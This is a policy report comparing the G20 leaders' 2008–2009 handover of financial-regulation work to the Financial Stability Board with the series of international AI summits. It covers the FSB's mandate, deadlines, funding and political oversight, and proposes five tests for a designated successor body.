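# The G20 Handover to the Financial Stability Board as a Precedent for the AI Summits

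## The G20 after 2008 and the AI summits since 2023

The Group of Twenty (G20) is an informal forum of nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its leaders first met in November 2008, during the global financial crisis. Within a year they had given much of the detailed work on new financial rules to standing bodies of regulators, above all the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which they founded in 2009. In November 2023 governments began another series of summits, on the risks of artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England. Both series began in response to a danger that crosses borders, and neither had a treaty or a permanent staff, so the G20's handover to the FSB is a natural precedent to compare with the AI summits.

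### The G20 and the crisis of 2008

The G20 began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. The Belfer Center's *The G20 Explained* counts twenty-one members today. *What Does the G20 Do?*, a guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, says they produce 85 percent of the world's output and hold about two-thirds of its people. The G20 has no headquarters or staff, its presidency passes to another member each year, and its members decide by consensus. Their agreements don't have the force of international law, so the effect of those agreements depends on what each government does at home.

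Presidents and prime ministers joined the G20's meetings in 2008 because, according to its website, coordination of the crisis "would only be possible at the highest political level". President George W. Bush hosted the leaders in Washington on 15 November, and the White House's *Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* described the meeting from the start as the first in a series.

In the G20's *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008), signed that day, the leaders blamed the crisis on investors who chased higher returns without checking what they bought, lenders who applied weak standards to borrowers, financial products that were too complex to understand, and firms that borrowed too much relative to their own money. They also blamed regulators and supervisors "in some advanced countries" for failing to keep pace with financial innovation and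 for not considering how their domestic decisions would affect the wider system.

They then said that regulation is "first and foremost" a job for national regulators, but that financial markets are global in scope. To address this tension, they called for closer cooperation among national regulators and stronger international standards where necessary, but did not propose a world regulator.

Banks are the clearest example of why the mismatch mattered. Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, described global banks as "global in life, but national in death". Howard Davies calls this King's most quoted line in *Bank regulators must beware lure of protectionism*. A healthy global bank moves money between countries as one firm, but when it fails, each country deals with the part within its borders, under its own law and at its own taxpayers' expense.

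The law made this worse. In the Basel Committee's *Report and recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2009), where "resolution" means rescuing or winding up a failing bank, bank supervisors found that countries had designed their crisis procedures largely for domestic failures and to limit the losses of domestic stakeholders. An authority with those instructions has good reason to hold on to any assets within its reach, even where a joint rescue would lose less money overall. The Basel Committee based its lessons on real cases, including Fortis and Dexia, two groups with large businesses in Belgium and neighbouring countries, and Kaupthing of Iceland. The final text of March 2010 added that cross-border finance had grown at an unprecedented pace before the crisis, while the tools for handling a cross-border failure had not kept up.

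### Standard-setting bodies and soft law

By 2008, committees of regulators had been writing international financial rules for decades, so the G20 leaders did not have to invent the practice. A standard-setting body is an international committee of regulators or experts that writes rules, which states then adopt at home. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, made up of central banks and bank supervisors, does this for banks. *International organizations*, a page by the Polish financial supervisor KNF, gives its size as 45 members from 28 jurisdictions.

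The Basel Committee (2018) states in its charter that it has no supranational authority and that its decisions have no legal force. It relies instead on commitments that members accept when they join, including one to apply its standards in their own jurisdictions within a set period.

The Committee might agree, for example, that banks must fund a larger share of their lending with shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. This standard would bind Canadian banks only once the Canadian supervisor wrote it into Canadian rules. Lawyers call such standards soft law, meaning international rules that are not legally binding and take effect when states write them into national rules. The article *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021) describes the aim as harmonising the members' banking laws "indirectly", through guidelines that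 the members develop by consensus.

Members follow non-binding standards in good part because the people who agree to them in Basel are largely the people who will apply them at home. The charter asks for senior officials, such as a head of banking supervision or a deputy governor, with the authority to commit their institutions. Members also submit to reviews of whether their domestic rules match the standards.

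Like the G20, the Committee is legally weak, but it is better organised. It generally meets three times a year, has a secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks in Basel, and must publish every draft standard for public comment, normally for 90 days. It answers to a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision, which appoints its chair, gives its work programme a general direction and endorses its major decisions. A body organised this way can continue a five-year job even when national leaders are focused on other issues.

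### The AI summits

Four AI summits have taken place so far.

- Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023. The United Kingdom hosted a closed meeting about the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the time, and 28 countries signed its declaration, by the count in Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*.
- Seoul, 21–22 May 2024. South Korea hosted a smaller follow-up after only six months, with safety still the main theme and the large AI laboratories more closely involved; ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration.
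- Paris, February 2025. France hosted the "AI Action Summit" with India as co-chair, and the theme moved towards investment and inclusive, sustainable AI. Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*, counts 58 countries behind the closing statement, while Sunil Abraham counts 61.
- New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026. India opened its "AI Impact Summit" to the public and put adoption and development first. Some 300,000 people came according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), and 600,000 according to Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, which Brookings also published.

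On either figure, New Delhi was a different sort of event from Bletchley Park. The Brookings writers, who were there, thought it was more of a trade show than a policy conference. The list of signatories grew as well. Sunil Abraham counts 88 countries endorsing the New Delhi declaration, while *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) gives more than 90, including the United States and China.

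The summits' change of subject shows in their titles, which went from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". Observers agree that the subject changed but differ somewhat on when. Hickok and colleagues group the first three summits together, as meetings about frontier risks, safety research and AI in the public interest, and place the change in New Delhi. It seems to have come earlier, in Paris. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from RUSI, a London defence and security institute, describes a pivot to "boosterism" there. Knott found nothing concrete about AI risks in the Paris statement, not even a mention of the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" during his visit, and the United States did not join the statement.

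The summits' change in focus reflects wider participation as well as any loss of nerve. As Brookings explains, much of the world wants to use AI and fears that costs and regulation will shut it out. A summit that includes more countries will spend more time on those concerns. Safety was still on the agenda in New Delhi, where Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, presented its new edition, and the declaration included a line on secure and trustworthy AI. But a meeting with ninety governments and several hundred thousand visitors has little time for any one technical problem, so another group had to take on any sustained work on frontier risks.

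Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the government's delegate is Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN. Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* reports that the United Arab Emirates will co-chair in Geneva and host in 2028. In March 2026 Hickok and colleagues still considered the Emirati role unconfirmed. However, Swissinfo reports that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, spoke of the 2028 summit as settled when he offered Geneva, and by July *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) treated the hosts through 2028 as announced.

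### A body that outlasts the summit

Leaders' attention moved on from financial regulation, and the G20 became less united. CFR credits the group with acting quickly in 2008 and 2009, when members agreed on $4 trillion in spending and far-reaching financial reforms, but describes a dramatic loss of cohesion since. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin stayed away from the Johannesburg summit in November 2025. The United States then took over the presidency. Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales* reported that it shut South Africa out of the year's meetings and narrowed the agenda to deregulation, energy supply and new technology. The next leaders' summit is on 14 and 15 December 2026 at a Trump family resort near Miami. In late November, WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) still described Putin's attendance as uncertain.

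The FSB kept working through all of this. Its chair, Andrew Bailey (2025), listed its current work in *Strengthening global financial resilience*, written for the Johannesburg meeting that three of the most powerful leaders skipped: a report on borrowing by financial firms that are not banks, a plan for cheaper cross-border payments and a review of how countries apply the rules on crypto-assets. The South African presidency had also commissioned a review of how the FSB monitors whether countries carry out what they agreed. Bailey also credits the FSB's reforms with helping to contain the shocks of the pandemic and the banking turmoil of 2023, but that claim needs independent evidence because he chairs the institution. His account of its continuing work is easier to accept, and the comparison relies only on that here.

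By comparison, the AI summits have little institutional machinery of their own. Velasco and colleagues describe informal structures, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat. Hickok and colleagues add that nobody tracks from one summit to the next whether governments and companies have kept their promises. The Swiss hosts of the fifth summit seem to see the problem, though their aim is modest. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* reports that they want to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue. Meanwhile, other forums have multiplied. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, count among them a United Nations dialogue open to all 193 member states and a Chinese-led organisation that 29 countries have signed up to.

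The lack of a secretariat does not settle the matter, though, since the G20 has never had one either. Several people who study the AI summits want to give them one. The memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, published in January 2025, before the Paris summit, considered designs from light coordination to an independent office, and asked the organisers to keep advanced AI at the core. Such an office would help the summits run better, whereas the FSB does the technical work that leaders have neither the time nor the knowledge to do, and brings them the results.

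A handover is a decision by political leaders to give a named technical body a written task while keeping the right to review the result. The body that receives the task is the designated successor, and it must pass five tests: the leaders name it, write down its task, set a deadline and require it to report back, and its members can apply the result in their own countries. The fifth test is the easiest to overlook, but a panel of distinguished scientists could pass the other four and still have no means of changing what any company must do. For AI, the obvious candidates are the network of government AI safety institutes, which test advanced systems, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a treaty organisation of mostly rich democracies.

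In 2023, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman drew on the FSB in proposing a "Geotechnology Stability Board" for AI. Few published works examine whether the AI summits made a handover like the G20's.

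## What the leaders handed over in 2008 and 2009

The G20 leaders assigned work to other bodies in writing, often with deadlines, at each of three summits: Washington in November 2008, London in April 2009 and Pittsburgh in September 2009. They relied most on an existing body, the Financial Stability Forum (FSF), a small group made up mostly of rich countries' financial authorities. The leaders turned it into the FSB because it was too narrow and too weak for what they wanted.

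### The Financial Stability Forum

After the Asian crisis of 1997–98, the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors asked Hans Tietmeyer, president of the German central bank, how the many bodies that oversee finance could work together better. According to the Financial Stability Board's *History of the FSB*, he proposed the Financial Stability Forum (FSF), the G7 endorsed it in February 1999, and it first met that April.

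Each G7 country sent officials from its finance ministry, central bank and main financial supervisor to the Financial Stability Forum. The standard-setting bodies, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also had seats. Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Singapore joined within months, and Switzerland joined in 2007. The twelve countries and territories then represented did not include China, India or Brazil.

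Helleiner (2010), in *What Role for the New Financial Stability Board?*, describes the FSF's busy first year and the long quiet period that followed. The FSF picked twelve international standards for all countries to adopt. It set up working groups on heavily indebted investors, short-term capital flows and offshore financial centres, and in 2000 it published a list sorting the offshore centres by strength of supervision and willingness to cooperate. By 2005 it had declared the list "no longer operative", and it published no more working group reports on particular subjects before the crisis broke in 2007. The Financial Stability Board's *FSF Establishes Working Groups* names Howard Davies, then head of the British financial regulator, as chair of one of the original groups. Helleiner quotes a later work in which Davies and David Green wrote that the FSF had failed "to carve out a distinctive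 position".

The FSF had very few staff, but a bigger problem was that membership carried no obligations. The IMF and the World Bank ran a programme to assess whether countries met the twelve standards, but countries could decline to take part, or take part and block publication of the results. Helleiner reports that 126 countries had completed or started an assessment by September 2008, but the United States, China, Argentina and Indonesia had not. Because FSF members did not have to be assessed, the United States, the most powerful of them, was able to promote the standards to the rest of the world without undergoing the main outside assessment itself.

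Developing countries had their own reasons to distrust the arrangement. They had little say in standards that drew heavily on American and British practice, and they worried about the cost of applying them. Some adopted the standards only on paper, which was easy where outsiders could not readily check compliance.

### Washington, November 2008

The leaders attached an Action Plan of 47 actions to their Washington declaration. They made their finance ministers responsible for all of it and marked the most urgent actions for completion by 31 March 2009, four and a half months away. They also promised to meet again by 30 April to review progress. The urgent tasks in the G20 text included these:

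- The IMF, the FSF and other regulators had to recommend ways to make the financial system less "procyclical", meaning less prone to amplify booms and slumps.
- The accounting standard setters had to improve their guidance on valuing complex securities in a crisis, when there may be few buyers to set a price.
- The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the standard-setting body for securities markets, had to review whether credit rating agencies had adopted its standards.
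- The Basel Committee had to study whether banks needed new stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe downturn, and help to develop them.
- National supervisors had to set up a "supervisory college" for every major cross-border financial firm, meaning a standing group of the authorities that oversee its parts.
- The FSF had to admit more emerging economies.

Other parts of the Washington plan were much vaguer and could reasonably be called a wish list rather than a handover. The leaders wanted a review of the differences between banking, securities and insurance regulation, for example, but assigned it to "the appropriate bodies" and gave no date. They addressed many other actions only to "regulators" or "authorities", and set no deadline for any of the medium-term actions.

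The leaders got a quick response where they did name a body and a date. The FSF met in London on 11 and 12 March 2009 and invited the eleven G20 countries that were not yet members to join, along with Spain and the European Commission (Financial Stability Forum, 2009). In the same week the Basel Committee (2009) invited seven more countries to join, including China, India and Brazil. Its chairman, Nout Wellink, said this carried forward the G20 leaders' call. IOSCO had already widened the committee that leads its technical work. China Daily (2009) reported in February that the old practice of a handful of countries setting the world's financial rules looked increasingly untenable.

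### London, April 2009

More members did not make the FSF any stronger. The leaders dealt with that at their second summit, on 2 April 2009, when they replaced it with the FSB. In the G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009) they gave the new board eight tasks. Two were largely the FSF's old job: to look for weaknesses in the financial system and see that someone acts on them, and to help national authorities share information. The other six were new:

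- monitor markets and advise on what developments there mean for regulation;
- advise on good practice in meeting regulatory standards;
- review the work of the standard-setting bodies, to check that it is timely and leaves no gaps;
- write guidelines for supervisory colleges and support them;
- support planning for the failure of a large cross-border firm;
- run "Early Warning Exercises" with the IMF and report the dangers they find to finance ministers and governors.

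The charter of the Financial Stability Board (2009) lists 24 countries and territories, double the FSF's twelve, plus the European Central Bank and the European Commission. Four international organisations and six standard-setting and central bank bodies also had seats. Mario Draghi, the governor of the Bank of Italy and chair of both the old forum and the new board, counted 64 participants. Most of the world's countries had no seat, and representation among the members was unequal. Helleiner notes that the G7 countries and Brazil, Russia, India and China each had three representatives, six other countries had two, and the remaining seven members, among them Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, had one.

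The secretariat stayed in Basel, at the Bank for International Settlements, and gained a full-time secretary general. The Financial Stability Board (2009) described the secretariat as "enlarged" in its press release that day, while Helleiner calls it "slightly larger" than before, so the leaders do not seem to have strengthened the Board by hiring people. Most of the added capacity was in the members themselves. They would meet at least twice a year, each represented by a central bank governor, a head of supervision, a deputy finance minister or someone close to that rank. Three standing committees would continue the work between meetings, one on vulnerabilities, one on cooperation between supervisors and one on how far countries apply the standards.

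The members' obligations changed most. FSF membership had required nothing, but FSB members committed themselves to maintain financial stability, keep their financial sectors open and transparent, apply international standards (including the twelve the FSF had chosen), and let other members review them periodically. These commitments were soft law, since the charter creates no legal obligations. *G-20 creates Financial Stability Board from FSF*, a trade press report of the time, found it unclear how strong the new mandate would be. The leaders had not mentioned even a "comply or explain" power, under which a member that ignores a standard must at least publicly explain why.

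On the same day, the leaders also published a progress report on each of the 47 actions they had ordered in Washington in November, and they set a second round of tasks with new dates.

Procyclicality in bank lending makes booms and slumps more extreme. In a boom, few loans go bad, so lending looks safe, and banks hold little capital against it and lend more. In a slump, losses reduce that capital, and banks cut lending just when the economy needs it. In November the leaders asked for recommendations on this problem by the end of March. The FSF assessed the work at its March meeting (Financial Stability Forum, 2009), and the recommendations came out on 2 April, two days after the Action Plan's deadline. The leaders then told the FSB, the Basel Committee and a committee of central bankers to work with the accounting standard setters to carry the recommendations forward by the end of 2009.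 The recommendations included a requirement for banks to build up capital reserves in good times and draw on them in bad ones.

The leaders kept one decision about timing for themselves. The international minimum for bank capital would stay unchanged until recovery was "assured", and would rise only after that. Raising it during a recession could have led banks to lend even less. In the meantime, the Basel Committee had to review the minimum and make recommendations in 2010.

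The leaders also toughened their position on hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy people and institutions. In Washington they had invited industry associations to propose a common set of best practices. In London they said that hedge funds or their managers would have to register with the authorities and disclose how much they borrow. This required public authorities because an industry association cannot make registration compulsory. The leaders asked the FSB to work out how a regulator in one country could get information about a fund whose manager is in another.

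### How the bodies divided the work

Existing bodies continued to write most of the rules after the FSB was set up. The Basel Committee wrote them for banks, IOSCO for securities markets and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors for insurers. The International Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the accounting rules that much of the world uses. The FSB's job was to review the work of all these bodies, find overlaps and gaps, and press for work that had fallen behind. The bodies agreed to report to the FSB but kept their independence and their existing lines of reporting, so the FSB could tell the Basel Committee that a piece of work was late but could not rewrite it.

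Credit rating agencies show why somebody had to coordinate. Before the crisis these firms had given high grades to securities that later collapsed, and banking rules relied on their grades. In London the leaders split the problem among several authorities. National governments would register the agencies and police their conflicts of interest by the end of 2009. IOSCO would coordinate compliance with its code of conduct, since an agency operates in many countries. The Basel Committee would examine whether its rules gave banks bad reasons to rely on ratings. No single authority was responsible for the whole, and if any of them had failed to act, the others' work would have been less effective.

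The leaders gave the IMF the lead in drawing lessons from the crisis because nearly every country belongs to it and it regularly examines their economies. In the Washington text, they described the IMF's focus as surveillance and the FSF's as standard setting. The two shared several jobs, such as writing guidelines for deciding which firms and markets are so important that their failure would endanger the rest.

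The leaders were more cautious with the accounting board because it does not answer to them, and they made something closer to a strong request than an instruction. They said that by the end of 2009 the accounting standard setters "should" simplify the rules on financial instruments and improve how banks record expected losses on loans, but they promised to respect the "independent accounting standard setting process".

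### Pittsburgh, September 2009

The FSB had to submit many of its reports to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, who met between the two leaders' summits. In their *Declaration on Further Steps to Strengthen the Financial System* of 5 September 2009, the ministers and governors noted that the FSB had expanded its mandate and membership.

On 25 September the leaders endorsed the FSB's charter in Pittsburgh, almost six months after the board had begun work. The Financial Stability Board (2009) explained that day that it had started immediately after the London summit, on the basis of the leaders' agreement alone. It became a legal entity, an association under Swiss law, only in January 2013. A clear assignment from the leaders was evidently enough for the bodies that met in Basel to start work before their legal form was settled.

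At the London summit, the leaders had left open what to do about "non-cooperative jurisdictions", places whose weak rules or secrecy put other countries at risk. Helleiner records that they now also gave the FSB this task, asking it to report progress in November 2009 and start a peer review by February 2010.

The deadline got the work started, and the FSB kept to the timetable, but it narrowed the task. In November it said it would begin with places both important to the financial system and weak in applying the relevant standards. In January it limited the first round to standards on cooperation and information exchange. In February it identified an initial list of jurisdictions, began talking to them, and reserved the option of naming those that still refused to cooperate by the end of 2010.

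The table lists four of the assignments from the three summits. Liquidity buffers, in the third row, are the cash and easily sold assets that a bank keeps in case many customers want their money at once.

| Task | Body | Deadline | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend ways to reduce procyclicality (Washington) | IMF, FSF and other regulators | 31 March 2009 | Leaders' review by 30 April 2009 |
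| Develop ways to share information on cross-border hedge funds (London) | FSB | End of 2009 | Next meeting of finance ministers and governors |
| Agree a global framework for banks' liquidity buffers (London) | Basel Committee and national authorities | 2010 | None of its own; the FSB and IMF report on overall progress to ministers |
| Begin a peer review of non-cooperative jurisdictions (Pittsburgh) | FSB | February 2010 | Progress report in November 2009 |

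### The five tests, applied to the FSB

The five tests of a designated successor (a name, a written task, a deadline, a duty to report back, and members who can apply the result at home) are this report's own. The G20 never published such a list, and neither Helleiner nor Draghi uses one. The tests come from comparing the 2008 and 2009 assignments that produced results with those too loosely defined for anyone to follow up.

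The leaders gave the review of banking, securities and insurance regulation to "the appropriate bodies" and set no deadline. If nobody had done it, no particular body would have been at fault, and the work could not have been called late. The FSF's history suggests that a name and a general purpose are not enough either. It had both from 1999 but drifted once it finished its first reports. It had also chosen standards for the world while several large economies had no seat and no member had to comply, which is why the yardstick includes the members' ability to apply the result.

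The FSB passes the first two tests easily. The leaders named it in London and wrote down its eight tasks in the same document.

The Financial Stability Board's general mandate has no end date, because the job of watching for financial dangers never finishes. Most of its specific assignments do have deadlines, which let the leaders see whether the board was delivering. A standing body with dated tasks seems a better model than a temporary body with a single deadline, because the leaders could set the next task as soon as the board reported back on the last one.

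The FSB also had to report back, though usually to finance ministers and central bank governors rather than to the leaders. This probably made the reporting more useful, because a finance minister has officials who can read a technical report and object to it, while a head of government at a two-day summit may only see a summary.

It is harder to judge whether the FSB's members could apply the results at home. They could for much of banking, but this is less clear for the rest of finance. The American members were the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the British were the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority. These institutions write or enforce a large part of their countries' financial rules. But Argentina, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia each sent only a central bank, which may have no power over securities or insurance.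 Some of the London commitments, such as compulsory registration of hedge funds, also needed new laws in countries where the authorities lacked the power, so they depended on parliaments, which were not represented on the FSB.

Since the FSB mostly coordinates, the successor could also fairly be described as a group of bodies with the FSB at the centre. The Basel Committee passes most of the tests on its own, because the leaders named it, gave it written tasks with deadlines, and could count on its members to apply bank rules at home. The accounting board does not, because its members are private experts who cannot change any country's law. The leaders could still use it, since governments and securities regulators had the power to adopt its standards.

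A body could pass all five tests and still produce standards that are too weak or that members ignore. In 2010, Helleiner doubted that the FSB could do everything its founders hoped, and thought it might have to limit itself to the less ambitious role of helping regulators cooperate.

### Did the leaders only endorse existing plans?

A sceptic could say that there was no handover. The technical bodies existed and had written a reform plan before the leaders met, and the leaders endorsed it.

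In October 2007, more than a year before the Washington summit, the G7's finance officials asked the FSF to draw up an agenda for regulatory reform. The FSF published its plan in April 2008. According to a later summary by the Financial Stability Forum (2009), the plan covered capital and risk management, transparency and valuation, credit ratings, the authorities' responsiveness to risks, and arrangements for dealing with stress. The Washington Action Plan resembles that list. Draghi wrote in *The Financial Stability Board* that the leaders' plan incorporated many of the FSF's reforms. He had a motive to stress his own organisation's influence, but Helleiner, who had no such motive, also finds that the plan's details followed the FSF's road map "very closely".

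In London, the leaders also endorsed principles on bankers' pay that the FSF had written, which came out on the day of the summit. Helleiner (2013), in *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013*, calls the FSB itself "not entirely new" because it succeeded the FSF.

So the sceptic is right about who wrote the agenda, but the leaders changed who took part, what membership required and who received the results. The technical bodies probably could not have made these changes alone.

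In the nine years after its first expansion, the FSF added only one country, Switzerland. Four months after the leaders told it to expand "urgently", it invited twelve countries at a single meeting. Pressure for a wider membership was already building, and the FSF might eventually have expanded without the leaders. But the timing suggests that they prompted the expansion, and Wellink said they prompted the Basel Committee's too.

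The obligations are stronger evidence. The officials on the FSF had in effect been recommending for years that countries submit to outside assessment, but the American, Chinese, Argentine and Indonesian governments had stayed out of the IMF and World Bank programme. In Washington the leaders committed every G20 member to undergo an assessment. In January 2010 the FSB's members agreed to be assessed every five years and to publish the detailed results. Timothy Geithner, the American Treasury secretary, explained in Pittsburgh why governments would want such assessments. He said that once they have all agreed to raise a standard, each has an interest in holding the others to it, because a country that lowers its standards to attract business would harm the rest.

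The leaders put the tasks in writing and kept the right to review the results. That is enough for a handover, even if the body already existed and someone else thought of the tasks.

The leaders were also able to move so fast because a plan already existed. They met in Washington for little more than a day and agreed on 47 actions, many of which rested on work that had taken the FSF six months to prepare.

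## How the leaders kept political oversight

The G20 leaders kept the right to review the FSB's work, but they have few formal powers over it. In political oversight, leaders or ministers set a technical body's agenda, receive its reports and endorse or reject its work. They can also control a body by choosing its members or funding it. The FSB's charter guarantees the G20 only reports. The FSB's own members approve its work programme, adopt its standards and decide who may join, and the Bank for International Settlements provides nearly all its funding. Governments keep control mostly through their own officials, who are the FSB's members.

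### The Plenary

The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), which replaced the 2009 version, makes the Plenary, where all members sit, the FSB's only decision-making body. The Plenary approves the work programme and the budget, adopts reports and standards, admits members, appoints the chair and can amend the charter. The G20 leaders have no vote on any of this. In June 2025 the FSB announced that the Plenary, meeting in Madrid, had confirmed Andrew Bailey as chair for three years, a decision the charter did not require it to ask the G20 about first.

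G20 governments do have their own representatives at the FSB, though, and more than at the start. In 2009, the membership list included finance ministries from 17 of the 24 member countries and territories. The articles of association that the FSB (2025) adopted at the same Madrid meeting list finance ministries from 21, because Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey have added theirs. This strengthens elected governments, since a finance minister belongs to the government and a central bank governor usually has some legal independence from it.

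When the FSB reports to the G20's finance ministers, most of them receive a text that their own deputies have already accepted in the Plenary, so the formal review is unlikely to bring many surprises. A ministry has its best chance to influence a standard while the FSB is still drafting it.

Under the articles, the Plenary adopts a decision without a vote if its members have had a proper opportunity to object and none has. One government can therefore block a decision without going to the G20, and a large one may not need to object formally. In July 2025 the FSB produced a new plan on climate risks but paused further policy work, and Reuters linked the pause to a retreat by the United States.

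Members may also leave the FSB at any time, or stay out of any activity that doesn't fit their "legal or policy frameworks". The word "policy" makes the second option broad, because a new government can change its policy much faster than its laws.

A standard is complete once the FSB's Plenary adopts it. The G20's endorsement adds political weight, which helps national regulators defend unpopular rules, but it isn't legally required. The charter has no procedure for handling a rejection by the leaders, but their own officials sit in the Plenary, so they would normally have stopped the standard earlier.

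### Legal form and money

When the leaders moved to strengthen the FSB, they set the goal and the deadline and approved the text, but they left the design to the FSB itself, whose powers were in question. In Cannes in November 2011 they called for an "enduring organisational basis" for the FSB, which then wrote the recommendations and redrafted its own charter. The leaders endorsed both at the FSB's request in Los Cabos, Mexico, in June 2012, and according to the announcement on Mondo Visione they wanted full implementation by their next summit in September 2013. The FSB used the opportunity to argue that it should remain "member-driven" and keep deciding by consensus.

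The Financial Stability Board became a Swiss association on 28 January 2013, months before the deadline. This gave it no authority over any state, but it could make agreements in its own name, and it signed one with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) the same day.

Under its agreement with the FSB, the BIS pays almost all of the FSB's costs. The FSB (2025) reported costs of 15.6 million Swiss francs for the year to March 2025, of which the BIS covered 15.0 million. The IMF, Hong Kong's monetary authority and the EU's authority for failing banks covered the rest by lending staff. The BIS also provides the offices free of charge and employs most of the secretariat's staff of about 40. The FSB does not pay its chair. The 2012 charter required a committee to look for independent sources of money, but more than a decade later the BIS still provides 96 percent of the funding.

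The agreement runs for five years at a time, currently until January 2028, and renews automatically unless one side gives at least a year's notice. G20 governments don't fund the FSB from their annual budgets, so a government that dislikes the FSB can't easily cut its funding. But the G20 also lacks control over the FSB's budget, which is the most ordinary means a parliament has of controlling a public agency. The central banks that own the BIS could threaten that budget, if anyone can.

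### One reporting cycle

The 2012 charter added an article on accountability, which the 2009 charter lacked. It requires the FSB to publish reports and to report its progress periodically to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, and to the leaders. In practice the chair does much of this by letter. The 2025 cycle shows how the G20 makes a request and the FSB reports back with the results.

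South Africa, as G20 host, requested a review of the Financial Stability Board's (FSB's) monitoring, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*. In June the FSB named Randal Quarles, a former chair, to lead the review with a small group of Plenary members. It promised an interim report in October and a final one in 2026.

Bailey took over as FSB chair on 1 July and wrote to the ministers before their meeting in Durban on 17 and 18 July. The FSB's summary (2025) lists his priorities for the organisation as better surveillance of the financial system, action on the main risks, and a more effective FSB. The ministers had requested one review, but Bailey told them what most of the other work would be.

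The FSB (2025) delivered its detailed reports for the ministers' meeting on 15 and 16 October. They included the interim report of the Quarles review, a study of how authorities can monitor the use of AI in finance, and reports on cross-border payments and crypto-assets.

In his covering letter of 8 October, Bailey reported that cross-border payments would not improve enough to meet the G20's 2027 timetable and that members had not fully carried out the reforms of the past 15 years (FSB, 2025). He also announced that the FSB would shift its effort from writing policy to monitoring whether countries apply it.

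On 18 November Bailey wrote to the leaders themselves. His letter (FSB, 2025) is under three pages and covers much of the same ground in less detail. It also names obstacles that regulators can't remove. For example, he told the leaders that the problems with payments were partly due to national policies such as capital controls, which limit the movement of money across borders. Since busy leaders may read such a letter quickly or not at all, its best use seems to be telling them which decisions only they can make.

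The letters are public and come on a known schedule, so the FSB can't easily hide a missed target and ministers can't easily claim that nobody told them. But the chair chooses what to stress, and he writes for his audience. In his article for the Johannesburg summit, Bailey tied the FSB's work to South Africa's theme of "Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability". His letter to the leaders opened instead with economic growth, and suggested that this was the time to "modernise" financial regulation to support it. The United States, which wanted growth and less regulation, took over the presidency on 1 December. Bailey may only have been tactful, but politicians also have a kind of control over a technical body when it anticipates what they want.

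### The American presidency of 2026

When the leaders' interest faded, finance ministers and central bank governors became the regular readers of the FSB's reports. They meet more often than the leaders do. *US plans to reduce the number of G-20 finance minister meetings*, from The Straits Times, gives the usual number as four a year, two in the host country and two alongside IMF and World Bank meetings.

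The United States had planned to take the G20 "back to basics", which *U.S. eyes 'back to basics' revamp of G20 when it assumes presidency* (The Japan Times, 2025) described as a return to the group's financial roots. That could have suited the FSB, but the United States said its top priority was to reduce regulatory burdens, and it also cut the ministers' meetings in the host country from two to one.

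Bailey wrote to the ministers before each of the three meetings that remained:

- For 16 April he warned that war in the Middle East could combine with existing weaknesses to set off several shocks at once, according to the summary on Mondo Visione (2026).
- For 31 August and 1 September, in Asheville, North Carolina, the FSB (2026) summarised his warning of a disorderly fall in markets, with frontier AI as a new source of risk.
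- For 15 October, in Bangkok, he turned to volatile government bond markets and sent a report on the responsible use of AI in finance and a note on stablecoins, as Swissinfo's *El supervisor mundial alerta al G20 de la volatilidad en los bonos* (2026) reported.

The ministers had more trouble doing their part. In Asheville they failed to agree on a joint communiqué, and the United States issued a statement in its own name as chair. News' *China asks US to follow 'equal consultation' after no consensus at G20* (2026) reports that China objected to passages on economic "imbalances" and "non-market policies", and Brown's *China's objections derail G20 finance statement* (2026) lists language on huge trade surpluses among the sticking points. None of these disputes concerned the FSB. *Líderes del G20 priorizan IA y seguridad comercial* (2026), from the local paper Progreso Hispano News, reports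 that the American statement included a commitment to sound rules for digital assets. But a chair's statement is a weaker endorsement than a text that every member has accepted, and a quarrel over trade was enough to prevent such a text.

The host also decided who could attend G20 meetings. In April the United States enforced its exclusion of South Africa by refusing to accredit the country's finance minister, according to The Straits Times' *US snubs IMF, World Bank chiefs from Trump's G-20 leaders summit* (2026). It couldn't do the same at the FSB, because South Africa's treasury and central bank are members in their own right and only the Plenary, where they can object, decides on membership. But the final report of the Quarles review, which South Africa had commissioned, was due in the year when the country couldn't attend the ministers' meetings.

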